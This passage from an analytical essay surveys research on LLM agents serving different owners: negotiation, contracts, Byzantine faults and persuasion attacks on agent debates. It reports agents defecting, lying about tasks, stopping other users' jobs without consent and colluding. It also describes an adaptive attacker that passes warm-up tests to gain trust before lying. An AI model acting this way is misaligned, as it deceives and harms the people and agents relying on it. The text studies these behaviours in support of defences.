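e · d · L > c + (1 − e) · f · b.

Suppose one fare report in a hundred is wrong and costs the traveller $70, and a check catches 80 percent of the wrong ones. The check saves an average of 56 cents per report. If it costs 2 cents to run and stops 3 percent of correct reports at a cost of $10 each, its total cost is about 32 cents per report, so it is worth running. If it stops 6 percent, the total rises to about 61 cents and it is no longer worth running. If the mistake is a payment that loses the whole $420 fare, the check saves $3.36 at the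 same rates and is worth running in either case. A single owner therefore has good reason to let most reports through and still check the expensive or irreversible steps.

This reasoning relies on e staying much the same when L changes. That is roughly true when all the agents have one owner, because most wrong reports are accidents, and a model doesn't misread a web page more often because more money is at stake. (Hard tasks can be both costly and error-prone, so e and L aren't fully independent.) But an agent that gains from a false report can wait to make one until the gain is largest. The organisation could then measure a low error rate over thousands of small transactions and learn little about the next large one.

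Many of the systems in use in mid-2026 barely relied on the assumption, because organisations rarely connected their agents by design. After talking to people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, Reid and colleagues had yet to see an organisation deliberately link different agents across several business functions. Even the start-ups mostly sold agents with narrow jobs. When a customer-service system hands a query to a specialist agent, it typically passes on the whole original context, so the specialist can read what the customer wrote and doesn't have to rely on another agent's summary.

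Reid and colleagues call this a snapshot of the early market, and a selection of interviews can't establish how common each design is. They also note that an agent with a narrow job is less able to solve unexpected problems, so firms have a reason to loosen the limits as they gain confidence. Some agents already interact without anyone planning it. For example, two employees' assistants can affect each other through a shared calendar or document, though each works for a different person.

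### When a customer brings an agent

The assumption is no longer justified when another party's agent joins the system, and the system's owner may not notice if it expects a human customer or supplier. Reid and colleagues report that by mid-2026, consumers' own agents, such as assistants built on the open-source tool OpenClaw, had begun to use companies' services. Consumers can adopt these agents immediately because they don't need approval from a risk or compliance department.

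The frameworks' defaults are poorly suited to an outside agent like this. Its messages arrive through the user channel, so the company's agents may give them a user's authority even when the traveller knows nothing about the messages. In a group chat, its claims can enter the transcript that all the other agents read. The company's agents may still share a goal and report honestly to one another, but they are now passing on the outside agent's statements.

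A payment rule that made sense when people filed claims can lose money once agents file them. Suppose the travel company gives a $50 voucher to anyone who reports a broken seat, and investigating a claim costs $8. When people file claims by hand, only 5 percent are false. Investigating would prevent an average of $2.50 in false payouts per claim, which is less than it costs, so the company pays without checking. Then travellers begin to use personal agents instructed to recover whatever money they can, and the share of false claims rises to 30 percent. Investigating would now prevent an average of $15 per claim, but the company's agents keep paying without checking because nobody has told them that the claims now come from personal agents.

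## When agents serve different owners

A traveller's personal agent and a travel company's agents may share the goal of settling a voucher claim quickly but have conflicting goals for how much the company should pay. The assumption that every agent shares the system's goal is then false. How much anyone loses from this conflict depends on what the agents can do to one another and whether they can make agreements they will keep.

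### A game that a team would play differently

Rosenschein and Genesereth use a small game to introduce their model of negotiation. Two agents each choose A or B at the same time. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row agent's payoff and the second is the column agent's.

| | Column agent chooses A | Column agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent chooses A | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Row agent chooses B | 2 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

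If the agents were a team, they would want the largest total, so they would choose B,A (the row agent's choice comes first), which totals 7. No other outcome totals more than 4.

If the agents have different owners, the row agent does better with A whatever the column agent does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the column agent chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 if the column agent chooses B. The column agent can work this out, so it chooses B, where it gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get from A. They end at A,B with 2 each, and the total falls from 7 to 4 even though neither agent made a mistake or meant the other harm.

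The row agent gets 2 at both A,B and B,A, so it would lose nothing by agreeing to B,A, and the column agent would gain 3. But the row agent's promise to choose B isn't enough, because if the column agent relies on it and chooses A, the row agent can switch to A, collect 3 and leave the column agent with 1.

Rosenschein and Genesereth therefore let their agents make binding deals. Each agent reveals a fallback move and an offer group, the set of outcomes it would accept. If the offer groups overlap, a fair arbiter selects one of the shared outcomes and the agents must carry it out. Otherwise they play their fallback moves. This solves the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent gains by betraying the other but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Each agent knows the other will never accept a deal to cooperate while being betrayed, so both offer mutual cooperation and must then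 carry it out.

The game in the table is harder. The row agent expects 2 without a deal, so it has no reason to offer an outcome that also gives it 2. It offers only A,A, the column agent offers only B,A, and they fall back to A,B. A side payment solves the problem, although Rosenschein and Genesereth's model doesn't include one. If the column agent pays the row agent 1 for choosing B, the row agent ends with 3 and the column agent with 4, and both prefer that to 2. With a payment of 2.5, the row agent would want to choose B whatever the column agent did, so only the payment would need enforcing.

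### When one agent wants something else

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, measured how a single agent with a different aim can affect a group. Four LLM agents shared a resource, such as a stock of fish, for up to 12 rounds. In each round they discussed how much to take, then acted. The researchers made one agent uncooperative in one of six ways, such as taking more than its share while talking politely, making promises it meant to break, or taking fish early for fear that the others would. A separate program wrote this agent a plan for the whole game and revised it after every round.

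With GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini, cooperative groups sustained the resource for all 12 rounds in every run and never overused it. An uncooperative agent could make it collapse within one to seven rounds. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average catch per agent fell from 120 to about 48. Greedy agents and agents that moved first to set the terms did the most damage. Agents that punished others did the least, because they acted only when someone else had overused the resource.

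Groups running on the other four models often failed even when every agent was cooperative. Cooperative groups on Llama 3.3 70B survived all 12 rounds in only 20 percent of runs, and groups on Mistral-7B lasted one round on average whether or not one agent was uncooperative. An owner who had checked only that the agents' goals matched would not have foreseen these failures.

The uncooperative agents had instructions to defect, so these results show how much damage such an agent can do, but they are very little evidence of how often a real company's agent would behave like one. Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2026) added a test of LLM-based defences in the published version. The defences detected some of the behaviours and largely missed others.

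An agent can also fail others by not doing work that would benefit only them. Economists call this moral hazard when nobody can observe the effort, and Bengt Holmström analysed it for human teams in 1982. Malenfant (2026) built a text game around it in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each of two agents must choose from a set of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, but it must accept a penalty for the query and give up a reward for its own work. It can then post a warning.

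To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team always succeeded if the agent queried and always failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share α of it. The agent's own work was worth 0.35 and the query cost k. Querying was therefore in the agent's own interest only if

α > 0.35 + k.

With a query cost of 0.10, an agent with a 40 percent share gives up 0.45 by querying and receives 0.40. It loses 0.05, although the two agents together gain 0.55.

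GPT-5.6 Sol never queried just below this boundary and always queried just above it, and Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved in much the same way. By contrast, Claude Fable 5 queried in 97.9 percent of the decisions in which it stood to lose by querying, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 percent. Both Claude models understood the payoffs perfectly when Malenfant tested them. In their written reasoning, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and accepted it to spare the other agent an unsafe choice.

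So LLM agents don't always look after their own payoff. But an agent that gives up 45 cents of its owner's money to earn 40 is making a donation the owner may not have approved. This generosity also didn't carry over to a slightly different setting. When both agents were free to act and the query cost was 0.15, Fable 5 queried only 5.6 percent of the time, and its teams never succeeded at any cost that Malenfant tried.

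### One agent for each user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied more ordinary conflicts, over a shared token budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for merging code. They compared a single agent that served all the users (the coordinator) with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They wrote 77 scenarios and ran them on up to five models. The users had no common goal, but their requests left room for useful compromises.

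In the token-budget scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each have a list of jobs to run overnight. In one, the jobs need 288 million tokens but the budget is 100 million. Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by the value of the completed jobs, as a percentage of the best achievable value. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64 percent. A team of agents reached 30 percent when they could message one another and 7 percent when they couldn't. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 percent.

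Part of this gap comes from differences in information rather than conflicting goals. The coordinator reads every user's request, while each member of a team starts with only one, so the comparison changes the agents' information as well as whom they serve. The clinic scenarios show how much that information can matter. The agents had to fit an urgent patient into a full calendar before a deadline and find a new slot for whoever they displaced. When each urgent patient explained everything in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's team succeeded 92.8 percent of the time and its coordinator 96.8 percent. When the facts arrived over several calls, the team's success rate fell to 56.9 percent and the coordinator's to 92.6 percent.

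Paliskara and colleagues then gave every clinic agent stricter instructions. Agents had to book a same-day visit without offering an alternative, act on information from a relative, and finish the booking before ending the call. The score for Opus 5's team rose from 70.5 percent to 95.3 percent, above the ordinary coordinator's 84.3 percent. This suggests that the patients' competing interests were not the main obstacle.

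The token budget looks more like a real conflict. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5's agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5's never did. Another LLM judged whether the owner's agent had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against a human's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This is as much a problem with the score as with the agents, because the score measures total value, which none of the users had asked for. If another user's agent stops a researcher's job, that researcher is worse off even if the total goes up.

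It helped to have a lead agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs by value, the Claude teams did better than the coordinator in scenarios with four or eight users. But somebody had to appoint the lead and decide what it should value. Two competing companies may not agree on that, though researchers in one laboratory probably can.

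### Agreement without a common goal

Liss and colleagues argue that LLM agents with opposed aims tend to end up agreeing, whatever their starting positions, and that the result may satisfy neither agent's instructions. They describe a "sycophantic collapse" in which one of their simulated website visitors agrees with the site's agent without having engaged with what it said. They base this claim on earlier research and on what they saw while developing their system, and do not report how often it happens.

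Their figures suggest that the drift depends heavily on the character an agent plays. When the site's agent had only a system prompt, it persuaded 0.6 percent of the visitors playing impatient young "digital natives" to contact an adviser, and 1 percent of those playing analytical sceptics about fees. For each of the other four types, including the recently bereaved, it persuaded more than 90 percent.

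Each such agreement gave the firm what it wanted, whether or not the visitor was better off, so the fact that two agents don't argue is poor evidence that their goals are compatible.

### What changes at the boundary between organisations

When one owner controls all the agents, it can correct any that work against each other. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that frameworks such as MetaGPT assume this single trust domain. If a financial firm's agent works with a hospital's agent, each may withhold or slant information to favour its owner, and no common authority can correct them.

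Failures are also harder to trace when agents belong to different organisations. Each organisation keeps its own logs, and legal or privacy rules may forbid sharing them. If a false statement from one company's agent leads another company's agent into a bad decision, neither company can see the whole sequence. Having the agents vote may not help, because colluding agents from several organisations can outnumber the honest ones. Ko and colleagues present these as plausible scenarios in a position paper and do not measure how often they occur.

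A designer who controls all the agents can impose a rule that is good for the system. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) observe in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* that when nobody has that control, a designer can at most shape the environment so that selfish agents want to follow the rule.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Kraus (1996), in *An overview of incentive contracting*, considers how an agent can use threats or rewards to get help from another agent that isn't benevolent, and concentrates on rewards. Agents could barter by promising future help, but an agent that needs help now may have nothing to offer later. She therefore proposes a system of money, in which a manager agent pays a contractor agent and any profits can go to the agents' owners.

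The difficulty is that the contractor chooses how hard to work and the manager usually can't watch. In one of her examples, a robot that belongs to one cleaning company wants a robot from another company to collect some garbage for it. The contractor can make a low, medium or high effort, which count as e = 1, 2 or 3. If it receives a reward r, its utility is

17 − 10/r − 2e,

and it can get a utility of 10 by doing maintenance work instead. Setting the expression equal to 10 gives the smallest reward that would make each level of effort acceptable: 2 for low effort, 3⅓ for medium and 10 for high. Medium effort brings in enough extra garbage to justify paying 3⅓ instead of 2, but the extra garbage from high effort isn't worth another 6⅔. The manager therefore offers 3⅓ if the contractor delivers the amount that medium effort would yield, and nothing otherwise. The contractor accepts and makes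 a medium effort. The manager never has to watch it and only has to measure the garbage.

This works because the manager can infer the robot's effort from the amount of garbage it collects. If the garbage might be in one heap or scattered over a wide area, a robot that worked hard may return with as little as one that didn't, and the manager can't tell them apart. Many tasks for LLM agents have this problem. A short list of flights may mean that few were available or that the agent stopped looking after the first page, so a contract that pays by the length of the list wouldn't reliably reward effort.

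### When lying pays

Agents that negotiate over money or work can also gain by misrepresenting what they need. Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagine engineers from several companies meeting to choose the rules by which their agents will negotiate. The engineers want rules under which no company gains by building a deceptive agent. Whether such rules exist depends on the kind of work the agents share.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have a delivery agent. A round trip to the near town costs 4. A round trip to the far town passes through the near one and costs 10. Ann's agent has parcels for both towns, and Ben's has one for the far town. Each agent would spend 10 alone, but one trip can deliver all the parcels. Sharing it saves 10 in total, so if they split the saving equally, each pays 5.

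Ann's agent could hide its parcel for the far town. It would then seem to need only a trip that costs 4, so the apparent saving from working together would be 4 instead of 10. If the agents split that saving equally, Ann's agent pays 2 and Ben's pays 8. Ann's agent offers to make the trip, collects 8 from Ben's, and drops off the hidden parcel when it reaches the far town. The lie cuts Ann's cost from 5 to 2.

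An all-or-nothing deal removes the incentive to hide a parcel. A lottery decides which agent makes all the declared deliveries, with odds set so that both agents expect to save the same amount. If both are honest, each has an even chance of making the trip, at an expected cost of 5. If Ann's agent hides the parcel, its chance of being chosen falls to 20 percent. But when it isn't chosen, it still has to make the trip to deliver the hidden parcel, so its cost is 10 either way.

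Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that with all-or-nothing deals, no lie of any kind pays in what they call a concave domain. In symbols, if c is the cost of a set of tasks, the domain is concave when

c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X)

for every set of tasks X contained in Y. In words, extra tasks never cost more to add to a longer list than they would to a shorter list contained in it. Deliveries along a single road satisfy this, and so do queries to a shared database. Deliveries over a network of roads may not, and in domains like that an agent can often gain by inventing a decoy task, even if it doesn't know exactly what the other agent has to do.

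The theorem gives owners a reason to make their agents honest, so honesty doesn't have to be assumed. But the owners have to know what their tasks cost and be sure that the domain is concave. Even a change that looks minor, such as replacing faxes with letters, can change which rules are safe. I doubt anyone could write down the cost function for most of what businesses now ask LLM agents to negotiate.

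### Contracts that LLM agents negotiate

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents can write useful contracts for themselves. In its game, CT-Bench, two copies of the same model cross a small board of red and blue squares. A player pays a chip of the matching colour for each square it enters, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. The players can promise to pay for each other's moves, and without a contract they can break those promises. Averaged over six models, they failed to make 32 percent of the promised payments, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The figure was 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B.

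In the most successful type of contract, the players negotiated before the first move over which squares each would pay for. A judge model turned their agreement into a structured record, both players approved it, and the game's code made the payments. The average joint reward rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 79 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without a contract.

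When the agreement stayed in ordinary language and the judge interpreted it at every move, both players finished only 46 percent of the time, less often than with no contract. The contracts covered about as many squares as before but rarely everything the players needed, and the players proposed fewer additional trades, often giving the contract as their reason.

Contracts helped less when the players were in unequal positions. On half of the boards, only the red player could reach the goal alone. Without contracts, no model found an outcome on any of these boards that left both players better off than if they hadn't interacted. With the automatic contracts, the blue player's average reward rose by 68 percent, while the red player's didn't change significantly.

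The scoring rules suggest why. The red player starts with 16 chips and needs six to reach the goal, so without a contract it scores 20 plus 5 for each of the ten left, or 70. If each player pays for one of the other's moves, the red player still ends with 70. About half of the automatic contracts on these boards were even swaps like this. Like the row agent in Rosenschein and Genesereth's game, which gets 2 with or without the deal, the red player gains nothing from such a swap, so its owner has no reason to sign.

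Wyse and colleagues also tried a contract in which players could promise each other points for finishing, which allows the missing side payment. In these negotiations, red players that made a take-it-or-leave-it offer came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Many of the contracts were very unequal, and on 39 percent of the unequal boards only one player was to receive any points. The experiments used six fairly old models, mostly with one run per board. Each model played only against itself, and a stronger model might drive a much harder bargain against a weaker one.

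### Who enforces the contract

CT-Bench's contracts are binding because the game's code can move chips between players and can score a player zero for promising chips it doesn't have. Zlotkin and Rosenschein likewise assume that an outside party can enforce a deal, and Rosenschein and Genesereth's agents have to comply. LLM agents that deal with each other over the internet have no such enforcer unless somebody provides one.

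Left to themselves, LLM agents don't reliably keep contracts or cooperate. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that agents broke contracts when it was convenient. Prompts that forbade this and incentives based on repeated dealings reduced breaches, but often substantially reduced the agents' earnings too. *CoopEval* (2026) compares four families of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation across four social dilemmas and six models. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), which summarises its results, every model defected in every dilemma without a formal mechanism, and letting the agents talk was not enough to prevent it. This result is in tension with Malenfant's finding that some models help at their own expense. The games and models differ, so an owner can't safely infer from either result how a particular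 agent will treat a particular contract.

A platform can enforce promises about things it controls. It can hold a payment until the goods arrive, or refuse to let an agent act too early. Paliskara and colleagues tried the second kind of check on group orders and bookings, where agents often completed a purchase before reading a message about what another user wanted. They blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, then reran the cases in which Opus 5's team had ignored a user's request, both with and without the block. The team honoured the request in 73.1 percent of the reruns with the block and 45.5 percent of those without it, so the block helped without giving the agents a new motive.

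If agents make promises about quality, someone has to judge whether they kept them. In CT-Bench, a separate model that neither player owns interprets the players' words. Two companies would have to agree on whose model to use, what it may read and whether anyone can appeal its decisions. Kraus suggests two other ways to enforce promises. Agents that expect to meet again may keep their promises to protect their reputations, and in a single encounter, one agent's owner can be responsible to the other agent's owner.

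Enforcement also can't cover circumstances that a contract leaves unsettled, and nearly all real contracts are incomplete in this way. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* cites a proof by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that no mechanism can bring purely self-interested agents all the way to the best outcome for the group when contracts are incomplete, but agents that give some weight to the group's welfare can close the gap. Incentives can therefore produce much of the cooperation that the benevolent agent assumption took for granted, though some benevolence would still be useful.

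The travel booking shows how much a contract can demand of its enforcer. Suppose the airline promises that its agent will always quote the cheapest suitable seat, and agrees to refund any overcharge and pay a penalty F if it doesn't. Hiding the $350 flight gains the airline $70 if nobody notices. If the travel company discovers the omission with probability q, hiding the flight pays on average when

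70(1 − q) > qF.

If the company catches one omission in four, the penalty has to exceed $210 to make honesty more profitable. The company can catch an omission only if it knows which seats were on sale when the agent gave its quote, and the airline keeps that record. The contract would have to require the airline to give someone else a copy before the payment agent charges the card.

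## When an agent's reports are wrong or dishonest

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers can't assume that every component reports reliably. A broken component can send false information, or send different information to different parts of the machine. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out how many sound components a system needs to cope with a given number of such faults in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, which describes the components as generals of an army.

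### Traitors among the generals

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes a group of generals who have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all make the same decision, to attack or to retreat, but some of the generals may be traitors who will say anything to prevent this. Lamport and colleagues reduce this to a problem in which one general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

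Three generals can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that those lieutenants obey a loyal commander if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says he was told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. For the same reason, Lieutenant 2 has to obey whatever order the commander gives him. A traitorous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

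Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so after the exchange they have the same three versions and make the same choice. In general, a group with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 members. The number of messages this method takes grows quickly, from 9 for one traitor among four generals to 156 for two among seven.

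Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. If the commander signs his orders, Lieutenant 2 can't misreport them, and if the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants can detect his treachery by comparing them. The loyal lieutenants can then agree no matter how many traitors there are. But a signature shows only who made a statement. If the airline's agent signs its claim that the cheapest seat costs $420, the planner can later prove what the agent claimed, but it still can't tell whether the claim is true.

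### What changes when the generals are language models

Lamport and colleagues guarantee that the loyal generals agree, but not that they are right. They also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt "a bad plan", but found this hard to formalise and didn't try. They reasoned that traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither option is clearly bad. This reasoning doesn't carry over to questions of fact, because if honest agents are evenly divided over whether a flight lands before nine, half of them are wrong.

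Voting also relies on working components producing the same output from the same input, and LLM agents often don't. Three honest agents that summarise the same contract will write three different summaries, which a program can't count as votes. Another model has to decide whether the summaries agree, and its verdict may also be wrong.

Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three agents misreads 10 percent of web pages. If their errors are independent, two or more of them misread the same page only 2.8 percent of the time. If they all misread the same pages, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, so the two extra agents don't reduce the error rate. The 3f + 1 rule still holds, but f is three on those pages because all three agents are faulty. For important inputs, Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate sources, such as several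 radars in a missile defence system. Similarly, a traveller may gain more from a second source of fares than from a second agent that reads the same website.

Unlike the generals, LLM agents can sometimes judge a message by its content. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found LLM agents more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional software agents. It proposes a vote that gives more weight to confident agents, and reports good results even with 85.7 percent of the agents faulty. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a lieutenant knows only what others tell him about the order, whereas an agent that can solve a maths problem itself can recognise a wrong answer. The agent can't use its own reasoning in this way to check a report of how many seats an airline has left.

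*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that the weighted vote relies on agents to report their own confidence, which assumes that even dishonest agents will report it honestly. In its proposed method, the agent that receives an answer works out how much confidence the answer deserves.

### How a stubborn agent moves a group

The theorem also doesn't cover agents that discuss a question in ordinary language and gradually change their minds. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes this process with a model that the social scientists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to explain how opinions change in a group of people.

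In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each agent has a belief, such as the probability it gives to a particular answer. After every round of discussion, agent i's belief becomes

bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)].

Here sᵢ is agent i's starting belief and bᵢ(t) is its belief after round t. The number γᵢ measures how attached the agent is to its starting belief, and αᵢ measures how reluctant it is to move from its current one. The sum is a weighted average of beliefs in the group, where wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j.

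A small illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how these quantities interact. Two honest agents start at 0, meaning they are sure that a cheap flight is still available. A third agent insists that the flight has sold out, and stays at 1 whatever the others say. Let λ be the honest agents' openness to influence and w the weight they put on the stubborn agent. The remaining weight, 1 − w, goes to the honest agents themselves, who both have the belief x. They stop moving when

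x = λ[w · 1 + (1 − w)x] + (1 − λ) · 0,

which gives

x = λw / (1 − λ(1 − w)).

| Openness λ | Weight w on the stubborn agent | Where the honest agents settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Fully open agents (λ = 1) end up completely convinced. In the first row, their belief rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three rounds and continues towards 1. Reducing w, the weight they give the stubborn agent, would only slow this down, because the formula gives 1 for any w above zero. When the honest agents stay partly attached to their starting belief (λ < 1), reducing w makes their final belief much lower.

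In the full model, λ combines the two kinds of resistance:

λ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α).

If γ is zero, λ is 1 for any α below 1. An agent that changes its mind slowly but isn't anchored to its original evidence therefore reaches the same position as a gullible one, only later. Abedini and colleagues suggest raising α by telling agents to evaluate a peer's claim critically before accepting it, and raising γ with stricter system prompts or by grounding agents in a verified database. If the model is right, telling an unanchored agent to be critical only delays its change of mind, though that may be enough if the discussion is short.

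Discussion also has limits in this model, because each agent ends with a weighted average of the group's initial beliefs. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) builds on this result. Averaging can cancel out random errors, but it can't produce an answer that every agent initially ruled out.

### Testing the model on LLM agents

Abedini and colleagues ran discussions using six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Groups of four to eight agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. Half of the 200 questions were about common sense and half about which software tool suits a request. The researchers gave one agent a random wrong answer and told it to keep defending that answer and rebut the others.

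Abedini and colleagues fitted the equation afterwards to the probabilities the agents had reported in each round. The agents never used it themselves. The equation accounted for 85 to 98 percent of the variation in beliefs, depending on the LLM and the set of questions. When the researchers fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh, it still accounted for 77 to 97 percent of the variation in the last three rounds.

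To measure the damage, they took questions that every honest agent got right without an attacker, and counted how often an honest agent switched to a wrong answer when the attacker was present. In groups of six, this happened 65 percent of the time when the attacker was at the centre of a hub-and-spoke network, 33 percent when everyone could talk to everyone, and 24 percent when the attacker was at the edge of the hub-and-spoke network.

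The model predicts this order. An attacker at the centre is the only agent the others hear from, while one at the edge has to convince the centre first. If λ is 0.5 and agents weigh their peers equally, the formulas in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* give the attacker 58, 31 and 23 percent of the influence over the group's average belief. These shares measure something different from the success rates, so the close match is partly luck, but the model gives the same ranking for any values.

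An orchestrator sits at the centre of such a network. If one owner runs all the agents, the orchestrator is unlikely to be the dishonest one. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), a press release about the study, Abedini describes an open network in which one provider configures its agent to steer a joint decision. The agent keeps arguing for its position through the normal channels, without taking control of the other agents or changing their instructions.

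An agent can have the same effect without being told to mislead. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models diagnosed plants from photographs and debated their verdicts. Grok-4.20 revised its verdict in only 1.3 percent of cases. The other two models cited its reasoning 446 times when changing their verdicts, although it was among the least accurate.

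Even an honest message can convey the wrong belief. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that every model it tested distorted beliefs when communicating them. GPT models, for example, exaggerated beliefs in both directions, while a Llama model shifted them all downward. When agents were fully open to each other's views, one-sided distortions accumulated during the discussion until the agents confidently agreed on the wrong value. Agents that stayed anchored to their initial beliefs resisted most of the distortion.

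### Persuasion and the size of the group

*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary that joins a debate among LLM agents and relies on coherent, confident and misleading arguments. A single such agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percent and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30 percent.

Kraidia and colleagues found that two standard ways of improving a model's answers can make a flawed argument seem more credible, which could make the attack stronger. In best-of-N sampling, a model drafts several answers and keeps the best. In retrieval-augmented generation, it looks up documents and draws on them in its answer. Retrieval can have this effect even when the documents are a poor match for the question.

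They also found that adding agents or rounds of debate didn't reliably help, as *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) had reported. Abedini and colleagues, however, found that attacks were generally less successful with eight agents than with four. Their model could explain both results. If agents divide their attention equally, each additional honest agent dilutes the attacker's influence, which approaches zero in a very large group where everyone can talk to everyone. But a persuasive attacker may hold a fixed share of everyone's attention, however many others are speaking. With λ and w both at 0.5, it would keep a third of the influence even in a very large group.

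Simple defences in the prompts didn't reliably protect the groups that Kraidia and colleagues studied. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* tested a team leader whose advisor gave misleading advice. The outcome depended heavily on the wording of the leader's prompt, the task, the number and order of the agents, and even their names. The standard prompt warned the leader that its advisor's advice was misleading, but a real team leader would seldom know which colleague to doubt.

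### Scoring agents on questions with known answers

Abedini and colleagues propose a defence that gives unreliable agents less weight. The system's owner mixes in questions whose answers it already knows, and scores each agent on the answer it gives before hearing from the others. The score appears beside the agent's messages. The other agents are prompted to treat these scores as their main consideration and to follow the most trusted agents instead of a simple majority.

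In the warm-up version, the agents answer ten test questions before the real work starts. An agent's trust score is the square of the share it gets right, so 80 percent correct gives 0.64, and the score then stays fixed. The combined version starts the same way but also updates the scores on a random 20 percent of the questions during the real work.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded, in percent. An adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts lying afterwards.

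| Model | No defence | Warm-up, ordinary attacker | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Combined, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 14B | 49 | 21 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 22 | 3 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 46 | 17 |

The warm-up works well against an attacker that lies from the beginning, but it makes things worse if the attacker waits until after the warm-up to lie. This is partly because of the scoring rule. An attacker that gets all ten questions right has a trust score of 1, while an honest agent that gets eight right has 0.64, and the owner instructs every agent, through the prompts, to follow the higher score.

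Random tests during the real work repair much of this damage, but on three of the five models the group still did worse with the warm-up and random tests together than with no trust scores. Random tests without a warm-up leave the attacker no trial period to exploit. Against an ordinary attacker, they reduced its success rate on four models but raised it from 10 to 16 percent on MiniMax M2.5.

The adaptive attacker had an unrealistic advantage because it knew which questions were the warm-up. However, Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might want to influence only specific decisions that the test questions don't cover. An airline's agent could answer every question about baggage and departure times correctly and mislead only about cheap seats.

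This trust score also needs someone who knows the right answers and can set every agent's weights. Abedini and colleagues designed their model for open systems with no central authority, and they had to relax that assumption to test the defence. A travel company could use the defence on its own agents, but it couldn't score the airline's agent on its reports about seats without the airline's records.

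### When a member of the team is the adversary

*TAMAS* shows what an adversary inside a team can do when the agents have tools as well as opinions. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, built this benchmark around teams of four agents working in education, law, finance, health care or news. Three of its six types of attack plant or disguise instructions, so they test whether agents obey requests, which is a different matter from believing reports. In the other three, the adversary is one or more of the agents:

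- A *Byzantine agent* produces false or nonsensical output, or sabotages the use of tools. (This is narrower than the usual meaning, since the traitors of Lamport and colleagues can also tell plausible lies.)
- *Colluding agents* coordinate to bring about a harmful outcome.
- *Contradicting agents* have similar jobs and give conflicting information in order to derail the task.

Kavathekar and colleagues ran 50 cases of each type on ten models, using three ways of organising the team in AutoGen. Magentic-One has an orchestrator, Round Robin gives the agents fixed turns, and Swarm lets each agent choose who goes next. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the models.

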